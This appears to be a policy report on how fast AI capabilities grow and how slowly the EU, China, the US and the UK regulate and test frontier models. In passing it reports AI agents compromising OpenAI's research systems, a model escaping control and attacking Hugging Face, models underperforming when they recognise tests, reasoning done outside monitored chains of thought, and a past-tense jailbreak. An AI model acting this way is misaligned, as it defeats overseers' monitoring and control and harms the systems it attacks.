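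Spending growth is probably the hardest of the three trends to sustain, since no industry can multiply its investment by 2.5 every year for long. If investment stopped growing but the other two trends continued, effective compute would still grow about 4.5-fold a year, and a thousandfold increase would take four and a half years instead of three. Developers could also run out of high-quality text, though they may be able to replace it with data that models generate by practicing tasks.

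Reinforcement learning may have given AI progress a temporary boost. It began as a small part of training budgets, so companies could expand it very quickly. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as overall computing power. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January update, predicted that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. Hobbs and colleagues include a similar projection for 2026. Growth in Anthropic's internal test scores had not slowed by October 2026.

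Developers can also slow down on purpose. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks that summer, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems. It then further restricted work on its Astra-class models, and their computing power fell by 59 percent in a week. But its researchers moved to other models, and the increase in computing power there offset about 85 percent of the drop. A rule that covers one kind of model may likewise shift work to others.

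### How much AI research AI does

AI progress could keep accelerating if AI makes AI research faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern," which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

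Agents succeeded in 79 percent of requests to monitor a training run, but in only 25 percent of requests to write the code that serves models to users. More than half of their successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks in the first seven months of 2026 needed at least one human intervention. People also supplied most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some researchers who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas jointly with an agent.

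Counts of agent hours or lines of code overstate the effect on progress. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but acknowledges that productivity almost certainly rose by less.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at results instead. Four researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno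 a la IA* (2026) reports that they attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If that is right, AI alone raised Anthropic's pace to roughly 1.7 times the old rate.

Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. Part of the speedup may have other causes. Naam notes that Anthropic was catching up with competitors for some of the period, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that increased spending and other inputs could explain much of the gain. METR warned that the earlier rate may have been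 unusually low and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

An experiment on older models had a more modest result. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already improved many times. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1 percent gain. With up to $10,000 per attempt, the two best models achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent.

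The largest disagreement is over what happens next. If AI did 80 percent of research work instantly but people still had to do the rest at their old speed, research could go at most five times as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and computing power for experiments may become another.

If AI takes over those tasks too, growth could become faster than exponential. If the first doubling of capability took four months and each later one took half as long as the one before, any number of doublings would fit into eight months. No physical process can continue like that, and Genewein and colleagues expect shortages and other frictions to slow growth eventually, but nobody knows when. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

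### The OECD's four trajectories

Hobbs and colleagues describe four courses AI could take by 2030. They used evidence up to October 2025 and gave no probabilities, because the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions. The last column of the table below combines their discussion of scaling with inferences from the drivers above.

| Trajectory | AI in 2030 | What would lead to it |
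|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | Larger models stop bringing useful gains, perhaps because they rely too much on memorized patterns |
| Progress slows | Does clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days; people review important decisions | More computing power and data still help, but less each time |
| Progress continues | Does many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month; still weak at continual learning and in complex real settings | Computing power, data and algorithms keep improving, and so do the results |
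| Progress accelerates | Matches or beats people at cognitive tasks and can revise its own goals | A new source of speed, such as AI taking over much of AI research |

By December 2026, AI had already passed the stalled trajectory, which has it staying near its late-2025 level. In METR's new estimates, GPT-5 had the longest time horizon of the models available in October 2025, at about three and a half hours. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had more than quadrupled that. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level. On tidy software tasks, the best models have also roughly reached the slow trajectory's 2030 level of two working days, or 16 hours.

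The third trajectory depends on AI doing tasks that take a month, or about 170 working hours. The table shows when AI would reach that task length from three starting points, using both METR's doubling time since 2023 and the long-run average.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4.3 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success: 16 hours in May 2026 | 3.4 | Mid-2027 | Spring 2028 |
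| METR's tasks, 80% success: 3.1 hours in May 2026 | 5.8 | Mid-2028 | Late 2029 |
| OpenAI's own tasks, 80% success: 16 minutes in October 2026 | 9.3 | Early 2030 | Early 2032 |

Even at the slower rate, AI would be able to complete METR's tasks that take a person a month before the end of 2029. It may not reach that level on OpenAI's own tasks until after 2030, or later still if Naam is right that progress on them is slower. The evidence therefore best supports progress continuing at about its recent rate. Anthropic's results are a good reason to plan for acceleration as well, but acceleration is far from certain because models have weak judgment on open-ended work.

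### Steady growth and sudden jumps

Fast growth gives some warning if it is steady. A regulator might decide that a task horizon of 160 hours would require new rules. If the horizon doubles every four months, the regulator will see a 40-hour model eight months before it needs the rules. If one new model quadruples the horizon, that warning disappears, even if average growth over several years is the same.

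One such jump was in how hard a problem models can solve without writing out their reasoning. This matters because most advanced models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor them partly by reading it. In spring 2026, the median forecast of researchers who had measured this ability was that its time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would be about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes in 2026. That left anyone who had planned to rely on written reasoning until 2030 with several fewer years to prepare.

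Steady progress can look sudden to outsiders when a lab keeps its models unreleased. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that someone who looked only at public models could have seen one jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. Scores from the unreleased models suggest a sustained acceleration. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with internal data and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

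How much warning governments get therefore depends partly on what companies choose to disclose. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that companies still decide whether to grant such access. If capability doubles every four months and a company keeps a model to itself for eight months, a regulator who learns of it on release day is two doublings behind.

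## Why rules arrive after the technology

Before a rule can bind anyone, a government has to notice a change in AI, interpret it, decide on a response and put that response into force. Each stage takes time for different reasons, so shortening one may not shorten the others. For example, letting a regulator demand documents from AI companies helps if it lacks evidence, but doesn't help a parliament that has the evidence and can't agree on what to do.

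The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, describes a mismatch between the speed of AI development and the speed of lawmaking. The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

### Noticing a change

AI companies hold much of the evidence that governments need. They know what data they used to train a model, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, but they keep a lot of this private. Bengio and colleagues accept that there are good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting intellectual property, but note that it can also hide the use of unlicensed data. Outsiders can't get the same evidence by repeating the work, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of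 dollars, a figure that has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

The European Union has started to use its legal powers to obtain this information. In late August 2026, the European Commission asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures, and it was reviewing the replies in October, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments to the AI Act let the Commission's AI Office compel companies to produce information, inspect them, and charge them up to 5 percent of average daily turnover while an infringement continues. These powers should help most when officials already suspect something, and are less useful for discovering an ability that nobody outside the company has thought to ask about.

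The spread of AI is hard to notice for a different reason. No single company sees all of it, and employment figures and robot counts generally don't show how people's tasks have changed.

### Interpreting the evidence

Officials who obtain a company's test results still have to interpret them, and AI testing is immature. Many tests use multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer by taking shortcuts. Good scores also don't guarantee good behavior with real users. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models trained to sound warm. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

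Testers can't anticipate every failure. Researchers have bypassed safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Models have also become better at recognizing tests, and in experiments some have performed worse in tests than elsewhere. Regulators in mature safety-critical industries can often require a product to meet a numerical standard of reliability, but computer scientists can't yet show that an AI model meets one.

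Interpreting such evidence takes skilled people. Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, argues that regulators need better technology and, above all, staff who understand new technologies and their problems. In *Governing Emerging Technology*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Thierer (2022) warns that agencies that try to oversee every innovation overwhelm their staff and budgets. He concludes that governments should rely more on flexible, informal rules, but the same facts could also support hiring more people.

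Some of the delay at this stage is deliberate. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* points out that regulators would waste a lot of effort if they wrote rules for every promising invention, since some fail. Rushed rules can also be too strict or too weak. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", similar to Collingridge's dilemma, in which a government that acts early may entrench a useless policy, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The shortest lag is therefore not always the best. A six-month delay may improve the eventual rule if regulators use it to learn how people misuse a new model, but probably won't if they spend it waiting for a company to hand over its files.

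### Deciding on a response

Many parties can block or delay a law. An American bill needs approval from both houses of Congress and usually the president's signature, while an EU law needs approval from the European Parliament and enough member governments. Thierer also blames political fragmentation and the near-permanence of regulation for the delay. Near-permanence probably lengthens negotiations because the losing side expects to live with the result for decades.

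The delay caused by lobbying is hard to measure because companies and officials do much of their negotiating in private. Governments sometimes argue on companies' behalf. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed to raise the amount of computing power at which the EU's strictest rules for AI models apply, to ease the burden on local firms. Commercial interests favored updating the rule in that case, so industry pressure can evidently speed up some changes as well as slow others.

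Competition discourages caution among both companies and states. A company that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Bengio and colleagues see a similar trade-off for governments, which may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow their own developers if they think other countries won't adopt them too.

Talk of simplification and protecting Europe's competitiveness also accompanied the EU's 2026 decision to postpone its requirements for high-risk AI, as Raposo (2026) notes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. In her view, the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but she thinks the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. The postponement may therefore have delayed a decision about the rules themselves as well as their enforcement.

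### Putting the decision into force

The same postponement shows that a law can be ready before the organizations that have to apply it. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the amending law gives two reasons for the delay. Technical standards, which spell out how a company can meet the AI Act's general requirements, were late, and member states were late in setting up some of the required national authorities.

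A new rule may also exempt older systems. According to Legal 500, high-risk systems already on the market when the EU's requirements take effect will generally fall under them only if their design later changes significantly. A private employer could keep using an old hiring system outside those requirements for years. Measuring the lag only to the date a law takes effect would miss this further delay.

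Liu divides the delay differently, into three lags. He had robots in mind, but the division also works for software that changes people's jobs.

| Lag | Start and end | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | From deployment to reliable information about its effects | Statistics count robots and jobs but rarely tasks |
| Institutional | From a verified signal to a substantive response | Agencies are organized around whole jobs, single firms and separate product markets |
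| Distributive | From a measurable effect on wages, hours or regional employment to support reaching those affected | Social protection often starts after job loss and doesn't cover everyone |

The observational lag covers noticing and part of interpreting, and the institutional lag covers most of the rest. The distributive lag is a useful addition because it can continue after a law takes effect. A government might create a retraining fund within a year and take another two years to pay anyone. The lags don't always come in order. Workers can wait a long time for help even when officials have excellent data on their situation.

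Liu proposes ways to measure each lag but does not estimate how long any of them lasts. Data on robots that use general AI models are still limited. Liu acknowledges that such robots may spread more slowly than their abilities improve, because companies have to buy them, certify them as safe and rearrange workplaces around them.

### A legal threshold that developers can get around

The EU's rules for powerful models show how quickly a technical rule can become outdated. A developer trains a model once, then runs it every time someone uses it, which is called inference. Lawmakers based their thresholds on training. Under the AI Act, officials presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). Its developer must then test it for weaknesses, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. An American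 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models above 10^26 FLOP. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared these thresholds and Britain's emerging approach, and found that none places any obligation on inference.

Training compute was a sensible choice when it largely determined what a model could do. It let governments regulate a few potentially dangerous models and leave the great majority alone. But developers can also improve results by spending more computing power at the time of use, for example by having a model reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites research suggesting that ten times as much inference compute often helps as much as three to ten times as much training compute. His rule of thumb amounts to

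equivalent training compute = actual training compute × *m*^0.7

where *m* is the factor by which inference compute increases. The table applies it to a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold.

| Inference compute per task | Equivalent training compute | Threshold reached |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10^24 FLOP | None |
| 27 times normal | 10^25 FLOP | EU |
| 720 times normal | 10^26 FLOP | EU and former US |
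| 10,000 times normal | 6 × 10^26 FLOP | EU and former US |

The model's actual training compute is the same in every row, so it never crosses a legal threshold. Ord notes that extra inference has limits, and that it helps most with long tasks and those whose answers are easy to check, such as math and programming. When he wrote, many techniques stopped helping beyond a certain point, although OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. That much compute is also affordable only for a few valuable tasks. The threshold therefore still works fairly well for everyday use. It is weakest for rare, expensive uses, which could include some of the most dangerous ones, such as a hostile state's search for flaws in the software that runs a power grid.

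The threshold has also become too broad. It was meant for a handful of exceptional models but could soon cover many ordinary ones. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that the threshold was based on 2023 technology and that developers would probably release tens of models above it in the following months.

The Commission can change the threshold without passing a new law, so slow lawmaking does not explain why it went so long without an update. In July 2025 Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would brief governments on plans for an update that September. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that made a review of the threshold a priority for the year but put off work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi found that the Commission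 had still not committed to an update, even though experts and EU governments had called for one.

One difficulty is deciding what should replace the threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests estimating capability from a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, which has the same form as Ord's rule of thumb. As a legal test, this would make a model's status depend on how each customer used it. Ord suggests keeping the high threshold and adding a lower one for models that developers have trained to benefit from extra inference, though he admits this would be more complicated and leave more borderline cases. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it. Officials need reliable capability tests to do that well, so the weakness at the interpreting stage limits this option too.

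### When the gap grows

Suppose AI capability doubles every *d* months, and a response takes effect *T* months after a change makes it necessary. In that time, capability grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*). Earlier sections used the same formula with the lag in years.

When the four stages follow one another, their lengths add up to *T* and their growth factors multiply. A government might take six months to notice a change, six to interpret it, 18 to decide what to do and 12 to put the decision into force. If capability doubles every 12 months, it grows 1.4-fold during each of the first two stages, 2.8-fold while the government decides and twofold while it puts the decision into force. Over the 42 months, capability grows about 11-fold.

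Whether the gap is growing depends on how it is measured. The table measures capability by the task horizon, and assumes that capability doubles every 12 months and that each response takes 24 months.

| Response begins | Horizon at the start | Horizon when the response takes effect | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 hour | 4 hours | 4 | 3 hours |
| In two years | 4 hours | 16 hours | 4 | 12 hours |
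| In four years | 16 hours | 64 hours | 4 | 48 hours |

The government is always two years behind and the ratio is always four, but the difference keeps growing. In general, the difference is *C* × (2^(*T*/*d*) − 1), which doubles every *d* months because *C* does. The ratio grows only if *T*/*d* rises, so a longer lag *T* or a shorter doubling time *d* increases it if the other stays constant.

People who say that governance is falling further behind often don't specify whether they mean the difference or the ratio. Exponential growth widens the difference even if governments are coping as well as ever, so a growing ratio is stronger evidence of a worsening problem. METR's measurements suggest that the doubling time, *d*, has fallen in recent years. If so, the ratio has grown even if governments haven't slowed down.

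Each month of delay also matters more when progress is faster. If a response arrives six months sooner, capability at that point is about 30 percent lower if capability doubles every 12 months, and 75 percent lower if it doubles every three.

The formula assumes that capability is a single quantity growing at a steady rate and that *T* is independent of *d*, although a frightening new ability might lead a government to act faster. It also assumes that lawmakers write rules for the AI they see when they start. If they allow for a year of progress, only the growth during the remaining *T* − 12 months takes them by surprise. In the table's example, that growth would be twofold instead of fourfold.

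The formula also can't show whether anyone is unprotected in the meantime. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the interval between important changes to AI systems with the time needed to assess and respond to them. It cautions that a shorter interval does not prove that the gap is widening or that safeguards will fail. Existing restrictions may already cover a change, and a company can postpone deployment until an adequate response is ready.

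### Does the law need to keep up?

Some legal scholars think the idea of a race between law and technology is misleading. Bennett Moses (2007) argues in *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* that most laws apply to new technology without confusion. Traffic rules didn't need rewriting when cars got electric windows. A Massachusetts court easily decided that a name typed at the end of an email could be a signature, because earlier courts had accepted typed names on telegrams. She writes in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a high-tech device.

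New technology does sometimes create legal problems. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, also from 2007, Bennett Moses sorts them into four types. The last column of the table applies her types to AI.

| Problem | Earlier example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| New conduct needs its own rule | Safety rules for railroads | Testing models that could help someone make a biological weapon |
| Nobody is sure how a rule applies | Whether an embryo in a laboratory is a person or property | Who is liable when an AI agent causes harm |
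| A rule covers too much or too little | A court treated the use of donor sperm as adultery | The training-compute threshold |
| A rule's premise no longer holds | Rules on land access that made little sense for railroad companies | Unemployment support that assumes harm begins with job loss |

"Technology" is also a poor target for regulation, as the title of her 2013 article *How to Think about Law, Regulation and Technology: Problems with "Technology" as a Regulatory Target* suggests. Her braking example in *Recurring Dilemmas* helps explain why. A law requiring anti-lock brakes favors one device, while a law requiring cars to stop within a certain distance on a wet road lets manufacturers find better ones. Even the second law would disadvantage a car that bounced harmlessly off obstacles. A law requiring everyone to preserve human life would never go out of date, but would give carmakers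 almost no guidance. Bennett Moses therefore doubts that careful wording alone can make laws last. She recommends that legislatures set fairly general goals and leave the details to agencies, which can usually update rules faster. She also expected the *Chevron* doctrine, since overturned, to help American agencies settle unclear points quickly.

A training-compute threshold is like a rule requiring anti-lock brakes, because it singles out one way of making a model powerful. A rule based on dangerous abilities would be more like a limit on stopping distance. But nobody can yet measure a model's dangerous abilities as reliably as a car's stopping distance, which pushes lawmakers toward technical substitutes that soon become outdated.

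*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes the objection further, arguing that the law must not try to keep up with technology, however fast it moves. In this view, judges should adapt general principles case by case, because forecasts are unreliable and early legislation invites biased enforcement and capture by industry. Kaminski (2023), in *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene*, gives a reason to doubt that this is always enough. Lawmakers have a particular setting in mind when they write a rule, and if technology changes that setting, the rule may no longer achieve its purpose. For example, a city might let anyone photograph a crowd because a stranger with a camera can't identify the people in it. Face recognition removes that protection even though the law stays the same.

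The objection is strongest against the delay in deciding on a rule. If fraud law already covers a scam that uses a cloned voice, no legislature has to pass a new law. In the 42-month example above, removing the 18 months of deciding would cut the growth in capability from 11-fold to fourfold. Using existing police, courts and agencies could also save some of the time needed to put a new rule into force, provided they have enough staff.

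General law helps much less with noticing and interpreting. A judge can't apply the law of negligence to an AI system without learning what it did and why. Bengio and colleagues note that harms from AI can be hard to trace to particular design choices, and that developers, application builders and users share responsibility. Much of the evidence a victim would need is in the developer's files. Courts also usually award compensation after someone has been hurt, which is too late when the danger is a large and irreversible accident.

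## How fast governments and international bodies have acted

Public bodies have taken from three days to more than 13 years to respond to developments in AI. These figures depend on which events mark the start and end of each period. Official records give dates for drafts, votes and entry into force, but they may not show when a governance lag began or ended.

### The AI Act, 2021 to 2028

The table below combines the legislative history in the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* with later dates from Legal 500 and from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk requirements.

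| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the act |
| December 2022 | National governments, meeting in the Council, agree on their version |
| June 2023 | Parliament agrees on its version |
| December 9, 2023 | Negotiators for the two reach a provisional deal |
| March to May 2024 | Parliament and then the Council approve the final text |
| August 1, 2024 | The act enters into force |
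| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain uses begin to apply |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission gains the power to enforce those duties |
| December 2, 2027 | Requirements begin for high-risk uses such as hiring (originally August 2, 2026) |
| August 2, 2028 | Requirements begin for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2, 2027) |

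The EU AI Act became law on August 1, 2024, but its first bans, including those on social scoring and on emotion recognition at work, did not take effect until six months later. From August 2025, developers of general-purpose models had to document them and publish a summary of their training data, but the European Commission could not fine them for failing to do so for another year. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand access to a model, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It gained these powers more than five years after it proposed the act.

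### Four months in China

China regulated generative AI much faster. On April 11, 2023, it released draft rules that included new requirements for training data and the accuracy of generated content. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Public consultation ended in May. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the final version on July 10, and it took effect on August 15. Guarini Global's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* calls it the country's first binding regulation on generative AI.

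Comparing the speed of the two laws is a little unfair to the EU because its law is much broader. The Chinese measures cover generative AI services offered to the public in China. The AI Act also covers medical devices, credit scoring, policing and much else, and it needed the approval of an elected parliament and enough national governments. Chinese agencies could issue their rules without a legislative vote, and they labeled the rules "interim," which suggests they expected to revise them.

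The consultation changed the text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023) found that the final version toned down several obligations in the draft and gave development and security "equal importance." Four months was enough for the agencies to hear objections and act on some of them. But a government that can bind companies this quickly can also use that power to control speech, and the measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values."

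### Fifty-twofold growth

The AI Act took about 40 months to go from proposal to law. At METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, the formula 2^(*T*/*d*) gives about 52-fold growth in the task horizon over that time, and about 1.5-fold growth over China's four months.

Both intervals start with a draft, which makes the EU look slower because it started earlier. The Commission published its draft in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released on November 30, 2022. Counting from that release gives both governments the same starting point.

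| Interval | Months | Growth in task horizon |
|---|---|---|
| China: draft to entry into force | 4 | 1.5-fold |
| EU: proposal to entry into force | 40 | 52-fold |
| ChatGPT to China's rules taking effect | 8.5 | 2.3-fold |
| ChatGPT to EU duties for general-purpose models | 32 | 24-fold |
| ChatGPT to EU power to enforce those duties | 44 | 78-fold |

China's speed advantage over the EU falls from ten times to about five, even if the EU's time is measured up to when the Commission could enforce its rules. The growth factors are also long-run averages. The task horizon barely rose in the year from March 2023, so frontier AI probably advanced very little while China was writing its rules.

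A 52-fold increase in task length does not make AI 52 times as dangerous. Suppose a cyberattack takes a skilled person three hours. If the task horizon rises 52-fold, from 10 seconds to about nine minutes, AI will still almost always fail at the attack. If the horizon only doubles, from two hours to four, AI goes from failing more than half the time to succeeding more than half the time. The danger also depends on who can use the system and whether defenders have it too, which task length doesn't measure.

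### What the EU changed along the way

The EU rewrote the AI Act substantially over those 40 months. The Council's December 2022 version narrowed the definition of AI and added provisions for general-purpose systems. It came out within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so most of the drafting must have predated the chatbot. Parliament responded to chatbots in its June 2023 version, which set out graduated rules for general-purpose systems and their underlying models, and named ChatGPT as an example.

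The final act sets general rules for such models and stricter ones for models with "high-impact capabilities" that could pose a systemic risk. The most relevant interval for these rules probably starts in December 2023, when negotiators settled their content in a provisional deal. The Commission could enforce them 32 months later, long enough for 24-fold growth at the same doubling time.

Late changes carry their own risk, since the training-compute threshold was out of date before the Commission could fine anyone.

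### Eight months to postpone a law

The EU can legislate quickly when it faces a deadline. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records that on November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Negotiators reached a deal on May 7, 2026. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that Parliament approved it on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council followed on June 29, and the law entered into force on July 27, six days before the original requirements would have applied. The process took just over eight months, a fifth of the time the AI Act took.

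Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission first proposed making the new dates conditional on the readiness of technical standards. The final law sets fixed dates instead. Legal 500 sensibly advises companies not to count on another extension, although the original dates were also fixed and were still postponed.

The postponement for uses such as hiring is 16 months, long enough for the task horizon to grow fivefold if it doubles every seven months. The effect will last longer for some products, because the regulation exempts systems already on the market, and the exemption also covers new units of the same model as long as the design stays the same. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned that this gives companies a reason to release their riskiest systems early (Soares, 2026, *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk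 Systems Dodge Oversight*). Software companies change their products often, which may limit the problem, but the exemption also gives them a reason to leave designs unchanged.

The same law contains a fast response to a new harm. After a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, Parliament added a ban on AI systems that create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built to make such images and systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce them because their developers failed to take reasonable precautions. The harm was easy to see, few politicians wanted to defend it, and lawmakers could add the ban to an AI bill already moving through Parliament.

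### Two states and Congress

California and New York have passed the main American laws on frontier AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broad safety bill in September 2024 and signed a narrower one, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a year later. The narrower law took effect on January 1, 2026, about 23 months after a legislator introduced the vetoed bill. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The governor signed an amended version that December, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws require large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents.

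By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive law on frontier AI. One of the more advanced proposals, H.R. 9363, is a modest bill that would write into law the Commerce Department's AI testing center, which now exists at the administration's discretion. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The bill would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need closer to $100 million.

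Obernolte made that case in July, the week OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped its control and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was a mild test of whether a scare leads to more funding, and in November the center's budget was still $10 million a year.

Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. Bills that have not become law by then lapse, so supporters of H.R. 9363 may have to introduce it again. Any bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

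The executive branch has made most federal AI policy. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order on advanced AI that assigns tasks to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. A president can issue such an order in a day, but a successor can revoke it just as quickly, as happened to the earlier order that required developers to report their largest models.

### Small offices and large companies

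Three public bodies do much of the work of checking frontier models in Britain, the United States and the EU.

| Body | Yearly funding | Staff | Can it compel companies to cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | No |
| US testing center | $10 million | Less than a third of the UK institute's | No |
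| EU AI Office | Part of the Commission's budget | More than 140, including over 40 in its safety unit | Yes, since August 2026 |

The figures for Britain come from the AI Security Institute, which also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Pisonero Hernández reports the EU figures in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British budget at almost six times the American one, while the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts it at about eight times.

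The companies have far more money. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year. That is more than $11 million an hour, which exceeds the American center's annual budget. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. At that rate, the center's entire budget would cover the AI use of about 17 researchers. OpenAI's real cost is lower because it doesn't pay its own list prices, but a government office buying the same service might have to.

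Pay makes the gap harder to close. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the specialists the center needs could easily earn more at private companies, and he suggested recruiting them for short "tours of duty." According to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), the administration has asked to raise the center's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. The same request would cut the budget of the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), by more than a quarter, excluding projects earmarked by members of Congress.

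Funding is only part of the reason the center is weak. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, according to *Who is Arvind Raman?* (Financial Express). In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) sent a letter asking about reports that the administration had ordered the center to stop publishing its test results. By November the center still had no permanent leader and was not publishing.

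The center continues to test models, and its technical staff have a strong reputation. In May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it examine models before release. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of unreleased models. But if the results stay secret, other countries and the public learn nothing from them, and outsiders can't tell whether the government acted on them. In October the administration reportedly planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* says the official reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move could give the testers more influence over decisions, though critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials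 will soften findings to please the industry.

The British institute can't compel companies either, but it seems to have more influence. Transformer found that OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses discovered by the British testers and none by the American ones. The British institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI and can report its findings directly.

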